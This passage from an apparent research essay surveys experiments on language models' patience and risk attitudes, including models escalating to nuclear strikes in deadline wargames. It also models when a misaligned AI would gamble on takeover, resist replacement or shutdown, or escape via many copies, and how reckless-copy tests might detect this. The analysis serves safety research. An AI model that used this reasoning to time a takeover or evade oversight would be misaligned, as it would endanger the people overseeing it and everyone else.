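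The researchers then tried a second method on the Qwen3 models, adjusting the later payment in each question until the model's answer changed. By this measure, Qwen3-4B was less patient than people.

| Who answered, and how | k per day | Value now of $100 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Gemini and Claude, questionnaire | 0.0016 | $95 |
| Qwen3-4B, questionnaire | 0.0025 | $93 |
| People, questionnaire | 0.013 | $72 |
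| Qwen3-4B, median of its flipping points | 0.018 | $65 |
| Qwen3-4B, mean of its flipping points | 0.076 | $30 |

The gap between the median and the mean shows how much the flipping points varied from question to question. Qwen3-4B had a flipping point on 26 of the 27 questions when it answered without reasoning, but on only 10 when asked to reason first. With reasoning, it often chose money today even when the later payment was 20 times larger. In one case it preferred $31 today to $620 in a week, which implies a k above 2.7 a day, over 200 times the human figure. Its answer sometimes contradicted its reasoning. Playing a heroin patient, it wrote that it would prefer $14 today, then chose to wait for $280.

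### Choosing money that arrives too late

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models could act on a time horizon. They wrote 960 prompts offering a choice between $20,000 in six months and a sum from $100,000 to $500,000 in ten years. Many prompts also set a date by which the choice had to pay off. If that date was one, two or five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

The study's main model, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage, chose the payment that would arrive too late 47% to 53% of the time. The model was mostly picking whichever option came first, so this near-even split doesn't show that it was indifferent between them. When the researchers swapped the order, it chose the same payment in at most 6% of cases. An older version of Qwen3-4B did worse, choosing the late payment 82% of the time when the deadline was two years away.

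Of the 30 models tested, several frontier ones, including the Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and o3, chose the payment that could arrive in time in 95% to 100% of cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues suspect that the Claude models follow a crude rule, "under ten years, take the short-term option", without checking delivery dates. But with these two payments, the crude rule gives the same answers as the correct one. Moving the later payment to year four would show which rule a model follows, because a model given a five-year horizon would accept that payment only if it compared dates.

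With no deadline, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the ten-year payment 94% of the time and GPT-5.4 chose it 88% of the time. GPT-5.4 chose it every time when it was $300,000, but only 62.5% of the time when it was $100,000. Someone indifferent between $20,000 in six months and $100,000 in ten years has a discount rate of about 17% a year, so GPT-5.4's answers suggest a rate around that level. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the later payment 55% of the time, but it too was responding to the order of the options. It chose the later payment 94% of the time when that option was listed second and 17% of the time when it was listed first.

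### Why the studies disagree

Changes in models since 2023 cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because Qwen3-4B looked both more and less patient than people within a single study. The questionnaire uses fixed sums, so a model that leans towards "later" for any reason gets a low discount rate (k). Searching for the point at which the model's choice flips shows whether it weighs the amounts against the delay. A model that discounts normally should become more likely to wait as the extra reward grows and less likely as the delay grows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no such regular pattern in most of the models it tested, including some that reason at length, so many models do not seem to weigh the amounts against the delay.

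Instructions to reason also have inconsistent effects, making GPT-4 more patient and Qwen3-4B less patient. The larger Qwen3-8B, reasoning as a heroin patient, chose to wait on 22 of the 27 questions, explaining that waiting would help its recovery. Actual heroin patients discount future rewards about twice as steeply as other people. The model apparently drew on advice about addiction rather than on how addicted people behave.

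The role matters in other experiments too. Goli and Singh sometimes got refusals on the grounds that an AI has no preferences, so they wrote the model's agreement to take part into the conversation themselves. The resulting answers show how a model plays a survey participant, which may differ from how it would weigh its own future, if it has any goals that extend into the future.

Models' choices are even harder to interpret when decisions unfold over time. In the job-search task that Cook and colleagues used, a model accepts a wage or holds out for a better one. Of their tasks, this is the most like the choice a misaligned AI might face between attacking now and waiting for better odds. They tested open-weight models from Mistral, Microsoft, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, most of them with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The models' choices fitted economic theory less well than in simple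 games about dividing money, and the preferences inferred from them were more fragile.

A model may also look impatient because it fails to plan ahead. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) accounts for this in games with several rounds by estimating both a discount factor and the chance that the model considers only the next step. An AI that ignores next year because it cannot plan that far may become much more patient once its planning improves, even if its goals stay the same.

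### Attitudes to risk

In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) gave 50 models five tests of risk-taking, running each test 100 times per model. In one test, a model had $10 and could bet any part of it, with a 67% chance of losing the stake and a 33% chance of winning two and a half times as much. On the usual reading, in which a winner also keeps the stake, each dollar bet gains about 15 cents on average, so a risk-neutral model should bet all $10. Some models always did, while others bet little or nothing. Each model was fairly consistent across tests and amounts, but models from the same family could differ widely.

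Ouyang and colleagues trained five models to be harmless, helpful and honest, and found that this made them more cautious. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models stayed more cautious even when told to enjoy risk. *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reported a starker change in a small Mistral model, which had mostly described itself as risk-neutral but called itself risk-averse 98% of the time after training on all three values.

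Part of this effect may come from models learning not to encourage gambling. A model that has learned to give responsible-sounding answers could call itself cautious, or refuse to bet, without being risk-averse in the economist's sense. Some of the trained models did refuse to invest anything.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) measured preferences from the probabilities that models assign to possible answers, which contain more information than the answers themselves. All twelve models in their investment task were risk-averse to some degree. But no single number describes any model's preferences, because they changed with the wording of the prompt, and adding an irrelevant option could change how a model ranked the others.

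*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found more stable attitudes to risk when it compared six models with 100 people. The tasks involved navigation, medical triage and investment, and the analysis separated how dangerous a situation seemed from what the model or person did about it. A model that was bolder than the others in one task was generally bolder in the rest. The models also varied less than the people did. If many companies use models with similar attitudes, those models could all make the same mistake at once, which a mixed group of people would be less likely to do.

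More recent models have moved towards risk neutrality in tests. In a benchmark published in November 2026, Mikaelson and colleagues offered models a choice between a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens and a bet with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. GPT-4.1 treated the bet as equivalent to a sure 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 to 9.29 and GPT-5.6 to 9.49. The researchers count 9.49 as perfect neutrality. The bet pays 10 on average, but the sure amounts are whole numbers, so a model that refuses a sure 9 and accepts a sure 10 will appear to switch at about 9.5.

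Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are more consistent because they increasingly just calculate the average payoff. GPT-5.6 Sol did this across very different situations, and its choices depended surprisingly little on what was at stake or even on legal constraints. This makes its behavior easier to predict, but it isn't obviously reassuring, since a risk-neutral AI will accept a small chance of success if the prize is large enough.

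Anthropic's models were an exception to the move towards risk neutrality, so that move is not an automatic result of building more capable models. Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse than the other recent models, more sensitive to the situation and less stable. Its estimated switching point varied by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time, which made no difference to the other three frontier models in that test. Opus 5.5 often refused to choose.

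### When caution looks like impatience

In people, risk aversion tends to go with patience. Leng and Nguyen (2025), in *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, found the reverse in language models. They identified a direction in the models' internal activity that tracked whether a model would choose a safe lottery or a risky one. Pushing the activity towards risk-seeking lowered the discount rate implied by the model's choices, and pushing it towards risk aversion raised it. The same push had only a weak effect on how selfishly the models divided money.

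A possible explanation is that models treat a delayed payment as risky. Goli and Singh found that GPT-4's explanations mentioned risk and uncertainty more often as the gap between the payments grew. If a model treats the later payment as uncertain, making it more cautious will lead it to take the money now, without changing its pure time preference ρ. A researcher could check this by repeating the experiment with a guarantee that both payments will arrive. If the link between caution and impatience disappeared, the model's apparent impatience would come mostly from the perceived risk of not being paid.

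The answer matters for attempts to make AIs safer by making them more cautious. A more cautious AI should demand better odds before attacking. If the same change also made it more impatient, it would be less willing to wait for those odds and would value deferred payment less, which could partly offset the effect of the added caution. But if the change only made the AI more distrustful of promises, its timetable for an attack might stay the same, and developers could respond by making their promises more credible.

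### Behaviour under a deadline

A known replacement date can lead even a patient AI to gamble at the last moment. The nearest experimental parallel is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline.

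GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when games had a deadline. It was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models without a deadline, but won six of eight with one. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3% chance of all six wins falling in the deadline games. On Payne's scale, 125 means nuclear posturing, 450 the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 full-scale nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one. Claude Sonnet 4 escalated to around 850 with or without a deadline, but it won all six of its games without one and only two of six with one.

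In one game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear campaign as time ran out. It described the strikes as "strictly limited". However, the simulation sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and it escalated this campaign to full-scale war. Gemini was the only model to deliberately choose full-scale war, also in a game with a deadline.

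The earlier condition for gambling, p > (C − F)/(S − F), helps explain this. A losing side with plenty of time may still recover, so the value of carrying on, C, is well above the value of defeat, F. As the deadline approaches, C falls towards F and the threshold for gambling falls towards zero. By the last turn, the losing side has almost nothing to lose by gambling. An agent with no pure time preference would behave the same way, so GPT-5.2's escalation is not evidence that it is impatient.

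The models' greater aggression in games with deadlines can't be attributed to the deadline alone, because those games also had different plots, including a fight for a regime's survival and fear of a first strike, which might make any player more aggressive. Payne acknowledges this but thinks the change is too consistent to come from the plots alone. Running the same plot with and without a deadline would separate the two effects. The sample is also small, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran every game in English.

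No model made any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a token gesture to complete surrender, in any of the games, even when it was losing badly. This weakens the hope that a cornered AI would bargain, although a model playing a proud head of state may not negotiate the way it would on its own behalf.

A deadline can affect an AI only if the AI keeps track of it. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that models negotiating under a time limit often failed to reach a deal when they were told the limit only once, at the start. A countdown helped, and a reminder in every turn to act with urgency helped more, although it didn't include the time left. The same models did well when the limit was a number of turns, which may be why deadlines had such a strong effect in Payne's games. A model that knows its developer will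 replace it in March may not behave differently in February unless something reminds it of the date.

### From small bets to large gambles

The 20-token bet cannot show what a model would do with a chance of taking over the world. The cautious AI in Forethought's example has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w). If each token counts as a dollar, it values a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 9.50 tokens, so it would refuse a sure 9 and accept a sure 10, as GPT-5.6 did. The benchmark would class it as perfectly risk-neutral, although in Forethought's example a promise of $394 was enough to keep it from rebelling.

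Larger sums would distinguish the cautious AI from a risk-neutral one. The cautious AI values an even chance of $2,000 at only $69, while the risk-neutral one values it at $1,000. Mikaelson and colleagues found more caution at higher stakes, in tests that went up to $10 million. A ceiling on utility would produce this pattern, but square-root utility would not, because it makes an agent give up the same share of the average payoff at every scale. However, the millions were imaginary, and the models may have been repeating the common advice not to gamble with large sums. Most of the bets also had even odds, whereas an early takeover attempt might have a 1% chance of success. People weigh small probabilities differently from large ones, and models may as well.

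Discount rates also extrapolate poorly. Qwen3-4B's questionnaire answers gave a k of 0.0025 a day, which implies that it should prefer $20,000 in six months (worth about $13,700 today) to $100,000 in ten years (worth about $9,900). In the test with no deadline, though, both versions of the model chose the $100,000 more than 93% of the time. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so this error is familiar, but a takeover would involve much larger stakes and possibly much longer delays.

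The choice of test can also greatly change a prediction. Suppose we put two of Qwen3-4B's measured values of k into the act-or-wait model as constant yearly rates, with the same improving odds as before. This conversion is rough because hyperbolic discounting becomes less steep with time. The AI would attack after ten months, with a 35% chance of success, if we used the questionnaire result, but after 13 days, with a chance of less than 2%, if we used the mean of its flipping points.

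Abels and colleagues compared models' results on preference tests with their behaviour. They gave models 24 different sets of priorities and measured the resulting preferences with 15 standard tests. They then watched the models play three games in which private gain conflicted with the common good. The test results did not consistently predict what the models did in the games, but a model's behaviour in one game helped predict its behaviour in the others. The preferences concerned fairness and the environment, so the result applies to patience and risk only by analogy. It suggests that developers could learn more about whether AIs gamble by watching them in long tasks where a reckless move can ruin everything than by offering them lotteries.

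Small money choices are still useful for finding models that have no stable attitude to measure. If swapping the order of two options reverses a model's answer, a discount rate calculated from its choices will predict little. A measurement is more credible when the model passes such checks, but a list of money choices cannot put a model in a position where it is losing and running out of time, as GPT-5.2 sometimes was in Payne's games.

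## Whether AIs would gamble more readily than humans

Nobody has offered people and AIs the same chance of seizing power and compared their choices. The comparison therefore depends on arguments about what each has to lose, how long each can wait and what each wants.

A misaligned AI might gamble more readily than a human because it has little to lose by rebelling. If it pursued its goal openly, its developer would modify it or shut it down. Its opportunity to rebel may also be brief, since a newer model could replace it within a year. And its goal may have no natural limit, so that the billionth galaxy is worth as much to it as the first. Most people, by contrast, dislike risk, care about others and fear death. Forethought suspects that risk aversion is a major reason few people try to conquer the world.

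AIs might instead gamble less readily than humans, because software does not age, and people can copy it and run a stored copy decades later. Human impatience may come from mortality and from an evolutionary history that AIs do not share. An AI with a longer future would also lose more in a failed gamble, at least if it benefits from cooperation.

### Having little to lose

How much an AI would lose by rebelling depends on how its developer treats it. Forethought compares paying AIs to a dictator giving his generals expensive wine. The generals already command troops, so the wine hardly helps them stage a coup, but it gives them a reason not to. An AI that gets nothing it values has little to lose by rebelling, like a general who receives no wine and expects to be dismissed.

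People in that position gamble too. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses foreign interventions, where a head of state usually knows more than the citizens. Suppose a leader is losing a war and will lose office if it ends now. Fighting on offers a 10% chance of a victory that would save the leader's job and a 90% chance of a far worse defeat. The citizens would rather settle. But a leader who cares only about staying in office loses no more from a terrible defeat than from a mild one, so even a 1% chance of victory would be a reason to continue.

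*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that a limited budget can produce the same behaviour in an agent with no taste for risk. The agent maximises its expected total reward but must stop when its budget reaches zero. In one example, a player with $1 chooses each round between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a gold coin that wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The gold coin pays nothing on average, but a player with $1 can lose only that dollar.

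If the game lasts three rounds, choosing silver every time leaves the player with $4. Flipping the gold coin first and then choosing silver gives an even chance of $13 or nothing, which averages $6.50. If the game lasts ten rounds, choosing silver every time leaves $11, while the same gamble averages only $10, because losing the flip forfeits the income from the nine remaining rounds. A player who starts with hundreds of dollars should choose silver in both games, because it would bear the full $10 loss if the flip went against it. In a small, informal test, three reasoning models that were free to think at length chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one.

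An agent with little to lose can still be cautious. A poor player with a long game ahead avoids risks because careful play gradually makes it richer. By contrast, the patient but insecure AI described earlier was willing to gamble at terrible odds because nothing short of takeover could make it safer. This difference suggests asking, for any real AI, whether good behaviour improves its position. Even a weak AI has a reason to be careful if developers keep trustworthy models in service for longer, but not if they replace every model on schedule.

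Harsher punishment does little to deter an agent that is already close to ruin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant with 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one answer to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, an average gain of 7. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100, an average gain of 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so its average gain is actually 8 from the moderate answer and 9 from the extreme one. It would therefore choose the extreme answer, even if the penalty rose from 100 to 1,000.

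The designer has to reward safe actions rather than punish risky ones. Similarly, threatening to delete an AI that already expects deletion would not deter it any further, but paying it would give it a reason to cooperate.

### What death and evolution do to human patience

Mortality is the obvious reason for people to be less patient than software. In *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Robson and Samuelson (2008) work out how much impatience mortality should produce by asking how natural selection would weigh having a child now against having one later. Waiting is a disadvantage because the parent may die first and because everyone else's descendants multiply in the meantime. If each person's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, selection favours discounting at the mortality rate plus the rate of population growth.

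Mortality and population growth during human evolution imply a low discount rate. Data from present-day hunter-gatherers suggest that yearly mortality ranged from about 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, and average population growth was close to zero. But measured discount rates run as high as 12% to 20% a year. A meta-analysis that Growiec and Prettner cite puts the average in experiments at about 33%, although economists use rates of around 5% to model whole economies.

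Shared disasters explain some of the difference between mortality rates and the discount rates measured in experiments. If 1.5% of people die in an ordinary year, and once a century on average a famine or an epidemic kills 90% of people of every age, average mortality is about 2.4% a year. But in a population with no long-run growth, selection would favour a discount rate of about 3.8%, because a rare collapse harms a family line much more than the same number of deaths spread over many years. That is still far below the rates measured in most experiments.

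Sexual reproduction may also contribute to human discounting. Rogers argued in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994) that because a child carries half of each parent's genes, selection leads people to discount by a factor of two per generation, or about 2% a year. Robson and Szentes replied in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (2008) that the 2% figure depends on a particular pattern of transfers between generations, which need not arise.

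The models agree that discount rates should vary with age. Rogers predicts that young adults discount more steeply than older adults, and *The Evolutionary Theory of Time Preferences and Intergenerational Transfers* predicts a U-shaped curve, with the lowest rates in middle age. So an AI could easily be more patient than a typical twenty-year-old and less patient than a typical forty-year-old.

AIs do not grow up or pass on half their genes, so the economist Robin Hanson expected the future to belong to "very patient risk-averse" agents rather than the impatient, risk-taking young men of science fiction. His *Evolved Preferences* (1997) cites a result that when agents reproduce by copying, selection favours those with almost no time discounting and a logarithmic utility function. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of its wealth would refuse any gamble that might leave it with nothing,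 however large the prize, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Such an agent would therefore not attempt a takeover that risked everything it had.

But this describes the winners of a long competition, which today's AIs have not been through. Developers choose which models to keep, mainly for their usefulness. *Long Views Are Coming*, an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, also expects competition to favour long-term planners eventually. It observes that machine learning systems selected for the final outcome of a game still tend to play by reacting to their immediate situation, and that "even immortals can prioritize the short run".

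The ability to copy itself could give an AI a reason to hurry. In Robson and Samuelson's model, an individual that delays reproducing falls behind at the rate at which the population grows. If rival AIs doubled their numbers every year, an AI that waited would fall behind at a continuous rate of 69% a year, even if it could never die. An AI with no pure time preference might therefore still need resources urgently.

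Some human impatience may come from noisy forecasts rather than the risk of death. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe perfectly patient agents who can make only noisy estimates of how good a future event will be. These agents sensibly give less weight to noisier estimates. If the variance of the error grows in proportion to the delay, the weight on an estimate t years ahead is 1/(1 + at), where a measures how quickly the noise grows. The same hyperbola fits people's choices. An AI that forecasts badly would look impatient for the same reason, and would look more patient as its forecasts improved.

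The argument from durability also has the flaw that an AI that could last a long time may still be replaced soon. The hunter-gatherers in the data had a yearly risk of death of 1% to 4%. If a developer replaces its models about once a year on average, each model has a loss hazard h of 1, at least 25 times as high. An AI benefits from not ageing only if somebody keeps running it, or if it doesn't mind being replaced.

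### Which future the AI cares about

An AI's loss hazard depends on what it wants to preserve. This could be the running instance, the single copy working on a task, or its weights, the numbers set in training from which a developer can run many instances. Or the AI might care only that some later system pursues the same goal.

Growiec and Prettner analyse a similar choice for people. If m is the yearly risk of individual death and M that of human extinction, a selfish person in their model discounts the future at roughly m + M when both risks are small. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family of constant size, discounts at M alone, because children replace the people who die. A gene discounts at a rate in between, roughly (1 − α)m + M, where α reflects how much of the genetic code reproduction preserves.

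The same formula applies to a model whose successor partly shares its goal. In the table, m is the yearly hazard of replacement and M is the yearly hazard that the whole line of models ends, for example because governments ban it. The AI has no pure time preference, m is 1 and M is 0.02. An instance lasts a day on average. The probability that a takeover succeeds rises over time along the same curve as before, p(t) = 1 − e^(−0.5t), regardless of which model is in service.

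| What the AI cares about | Closest human parallel | Effective discount rate, per year | Odds at which an attempt becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running instance | None | 365 | 0.1% |
| Its own weights | A selfish person | 1.02 | 33% |
| A successor that preserves 90% of what it values | A gene | 0.12 | 81% |
| A successor with the same goal | A family line | 0.02 | 96% |

The same software could therefore be desperate or very patient. The case in the first row is mostly theoretical, because an instance that lasts a day can hardly complete a takeover that takes months. Such an instance could still take smaller risks, such as trying to prevent its own shutdown.

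Pure time preference ρ would add to the rate in every row. For an instance, it is easy to confuse with the hazard. One instance might want to keep running for its own sake, while another might care only about its score when the task ends. Both ignore next year. If somebody promised to keep them running, only the first would begin to plan for next year, because the promise wouldn't extend the second's fixed time horizon.

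A successor may also have a different ρ. Suppose it wants paperclips as much as the current model does but cares only about those made this month. It would give up long-term production for a quick batch, so the current model would value its victory less, which means a lower α in the formula.

Caring about successors also removes one motive for takeover. An AI that cares about its own weights could become much safer by seizing control, because that would end a hazard of 1 a year. An AI that is content with any successor sharing its goal has less to gain, because it already faces a hazard of only 0.02. But M, the risk that its whole line ends, remains. A successor with the same goal does not protect against that risk, just as having children does not protect a family against human extinction. News of a coming worldwide ban could therefore lead even an AI that had been willing to let later models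 act to move sooner, while the retirement of a single model would not.

### Caution, attachments and fear of death

People usually want more resources only up to a point, and most would have no use for a galaxy. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might always want more, so it might accept gambles for vast resources that most people would refuse. Whether real AIs have such goals is uncertain, and an AI whose goal is to finish a task well might have no use for vast resources. In tests with small sums, models range from risk-averse to roughly risk-neutral.

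Some people have unbounded goals too. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible may value the ten-thousandth life as much as the first, and so be almost risk-neutral about charitable donations. Such people don't usually try to seize power, perhaps because they also object to violence or doubt their own judgement. An AI without those values would lack that restraint.

People rarely attempt world conquest, but that is weak evidence that they are cautious, because hardly anyone has a realistic chance of succeeding. A would-be ruler must recruit thousands of people, any of whom could refuse or inform on the plot. Generals have better odds than most people, and some do stage coups. An AI that could run a million copies of itself might need few human accomplices. To fairly compare how willing humans and AIs are to gamble, we would have to ask what people would do if they had the AI's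 odds.

Attachments can make someone more or less willing to gamble. A parent may avoid danger for the sake of a child, or rob a pharmacy to get the child medicine. A misaligned AI may also have attachments, for instance to a user or to other copies of the same model. These could restrain or provoke it, depending on whether the people or things it cares about would be better off if it gambled.

Copying makes the greatest difference to the fear of death. A person who attempts a coup risks the only life they have, whereas an AI instance that cares about its weights risks almost nothing if failure would only end its session. If a thousand instances each had an independent 0.1% chance of escaping, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would escape. This assumes that humans don't notice the early failures or don't respond to them. If one failed attempt led the developer to retrain the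 model, all the instances would lose what they had been working towards, so they would collectively have a reason to hold back.

Copies can also make gambling more dangerous for an AI. Robson and Samuelson show that a population's growth depends on whether its members share a risk. Suppose each member has an even chance each year of multiplying by 1.8 or by 0.4. If the outcomes are independent, the population grows by 10% a year. If everyone has the same luck, good and bad years multiply together, and over time the population shrinks by about 15% a year. Natural selection therefore works against gambles that a whole population takes together. Instances of one model tend to reason alike, so they could all stake everything on the same mistaken belief. An AI that cared about the long-run survival of its line should be wary of this, but it may never have been penalized for a shared disaster in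 training.

### People who would accept the coin flip

The essay *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes a gamble that some people might accept for selfish reasons. Humanity could activate a very advanced AI today, with a 50% risk of extinction, or in 70 years, with a 1% risk. If it goes well, the AI would cure ageing. A 55-year-old will probably be dead in 70 years, so waiting would give them another 15 to 50 years of ordinary life, while activating the AI today would give them an even chance of living for millennia.

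*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes similar calculations for everyone now alive. If superintelligence kept mortality at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average, compared with about 40 otherwise. Launching it immediately would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, and deliberately leaves aside the interests of people who do not exist yet.

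Like a patient AI that expects to be replaced, the 55-year-old faces a steady risk that a successful gamble would nearly eliminate. Suppose the 55-year-old has a 4% chance of dying each year, and so can expect to live 25 more years. At a discount rate of ρ, remaining life is worth 1/(ρ + 0.04) without the AI and 1/(ρ + 0.0007) after a success. The coin flip is better if ρ is below about 3.9% a year. At 33%, the average rate found in experiments, the person would refuse.

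Impatience makes people more careful in this example because the gamble only lengthens life. Bostrom finds that a higher discount rate then leads to a later launch. If superintelligence would also make life much better, he finds that a higher rate leads to an earlier launch, because impatient people do not want to wait for the improvement.

Risk aversion matters as much. Bostrom writes that few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them immediately. Someone who values the next 25 years more than half as much as living forever should also refuse the essay's coin flip, however many millennia it offers.

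The essay says that someone who cared about all future generations would find the coin flip abhorrent, because it risks quadrillions of lives to benefit the people alive today. A commenter replied that the disagreement is more about how much people value the distant future than about selfishness. The arithmetic supports this. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a future that begins 70 years later is worth about half as much. Waiting then preserves 99% of that half, or about 49.5% of the full value, slightly less than the 50% that the coin flip offers. So an altruist who discounted at just over 1% a year might also take the bet, if the next 70 years of ordinary life counted for little by comparison.

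*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole. But age and self-interest don't determine what a given person will do. Bostrom says that, in principle, people who are old, sick or poor should prefer an earlier launch. Yet Haggstrom, aged 58, replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead*, calling the case for acceleration abhorrent and worrying about being killed by AI before turning 65.

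A misaligned AI might care about the distant future as much as an altruist does and still be more willing to gamble. The altruist expects the future to go well without the gamble, so caring about the next billion years makes the altruist careful not to put that future at risk. An AI that wants a universe full of paperclips expects humans to fill it with other things. Almost nothing it wants will happen by default, so the same concern for the future makes it bolder.

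### When AIs would gamble more, and when less

An AI would accept worse odds than most people if it gained little from cooperating and its developer would soon replace it however well it behaved. It would also have to dislike the idea of a successor taking over, and want much more than humans were willing to give it. The gains from gambling would have to come soon enough to matter to it. An AI that cares only about its current task doesn't meet this last condition, and might take many small risks without ever trying to seize power.

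Removing only some of these conditions may delay an attempt without preventing it. The AI in the table that is happy with a matching successor would let its line of successors wait for a 96% chance of success, which few human plotters have ever had. It is more cautious than a rebel who acts on a 10% chance, but a successor would still make the attempt eventually if the odds kept improving.

An AI would refuse even fairly good odds if it had a limited appetite for more and a comfortable position that it expected to keep. For the cautious AI in Forethought's example, a very small wage is enough. With a trusted wage of $50 a year, it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 50% if it expected to last two years on average, or above 91% if it expected to last twenty. Security makes this AI more careful because its wages already bring it close to the most utility it could have.

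Such an AI would gamble less readily than a president about to lose both a war and the presidency, or a dying patient who hopes a superintelligence will find a cure. It could become as reckless as either if it learned that the developer planned to stop paying it and delete it.

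## Early failures that can be caught and later ones that cannot

An AI that gambles at poor odds will usually lose, and humans may be better off because they can stop the attempt while the AI is still weak and learn from it that the AI is misaligned. A patient AI doesn't give them this opportunity. In the act-or-wait model, the most patient of the three AIs attacked when its chance of success was 91%, and the most impatient attacked when its chance was 9%.

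In the story of CoCo-Q, a misaligned model never found an opportunity worth the risk. Redwood Research thinks things went wrong largely because humans never learned that CoCo-Q was misaligned, so they were no more careful when they deployed its successor.

Still, a 9% chance of losing control of the world is a very large risk to take for a warning. Whether a reckless AI is better for humans than a patient one depends on how likely its attempt to take control is to succeed, and on whether people would recognise a failed attempt as a takeover attempt.

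### Testing a deliberately reckless copy

In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed testing a version of an AI with a higher discount rate and a stronger preference for risk. An AI that is waiting to attack expects better odds later and does not want to lose what it has. A version that gives little weight to the future and favors risky bets has less reason to hide its intentions. If that version attacks during the test, the original may have the same goal and be waiting for a better chance.

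An AI that loves risk will try at lower odds. If victory would give it ten times the wealth it already has, it needs a 10% chance of winning if its utility equals its wealth, but only a 1% chance if its utility is the square of its wealth.

Too high a discount rate, however, would remove the temptation to attack if the prize took years to arrive. Even a risk-loving AI would not be tempted if it judged gambles by their present value, because a certain victory would be worth less to it than continuing to cooperate. A tester who set the discount rate too high might therefore see a dangerous AI behave perfectly. The test should offer a prize the AI could enjoy quickly.

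The main objection is that the altered AI's behaviour may not predict the original's. A developer can lower the discount factor γ in a program that plans with an explicit one, and leave its goal alone. A language model may contain no such number, so the developer would have to retrain it or alter its internal activity, and either could change more than intended. Leng and Nguyen found that pushing language models towards risk-seeking made them look more patient, so the two changes the test requires may work against each other.

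Suppose that 20% of models are misaligned and that the altered copy of a misaligned model attacks 60% of the time. The alteration also damages good habits, so the altered copy of a well-behaved model attacks 15% of the time. An attack would then raise the probability that the original is misaligned from 20% to 50%, and the absence of an attack would lower it to about 11%. Either result would be useful but not conclusive. If the alteration made copies of well-behaved models attack as often as copies of misaligned ones, the result would not help distinguish them.

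One advantage of the altered copy is that, if it really has lost interest in the future, it has much less reason than a patient original to fake good behaviour in tests.

### Why a bad forecaster might attack first

Developers may not need to make an AI reckless on purpose if some turn out that way by accident. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that if many AIs are plotting, the first to attack will be the one that most overestimates its chances. The title refers to a video game player who charges in while the rest of the team is still planning.

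titotal simulates a thousand AIs that are secretly preparing to take over. Each really needs ten years to reach an 80% chance of victory, but has to estimate this for itself, and the estimates vary around the truth with a standard deviation of two years. Most of the AIs are roughly right. The first attack, though, comes from whichever AI has the lowest estimate, most often after about 3.8 years. With ten AIs, the most likely time is about 7.5 years. Only with three is there a reasonable chance (one in eight) that nobody attacks too early.

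In another version, developers release new models over five years. The early models would need ten years to prepare and estimate this poorly, while the last need only one year and estimate it better. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, before the most capable models were released, and the median attacker was 7.6 years too early.

These results assume that the AIs make independent errors. Models that share designs and training data may also share errors. If shared errors caused 90% of the variance in the thousand estimates, the first attack would come after about eight years on average, and there would be about a 14% chance that no AI attacked too early.

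A premature attack could also have a substantial chance of success. If an AI's odds follow the same kind of curve as in the act-or-wait model, rising quickly at first and reaching 80% after ten years, they would already be 46% at 3.8 years. If the odds instead doubled every year to reach 80% after ten years, an attack at 3.8 years would have only about a 1% chance. titotal's argument is much more reassuring in the second case, but nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

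Developers will try to block attacks by their AIs, and weak attacks will be the easiest to block. The better developers are at this, the more capable an AI has to be before anyone outside the company sees it attack.

titotal did find settings in which the AIs win. When models arrived over 50 years and the preparation they needed fell from 100 years to one, the early models were still preparing, despite their overconfidence, when fast and accurate ones appeared. Lowering the starting figure from 100 years to 70 was enough to make the first attack premature again. titotal also accepts that the argument would fail if an AI went from harmless to unstoppable very quickly.

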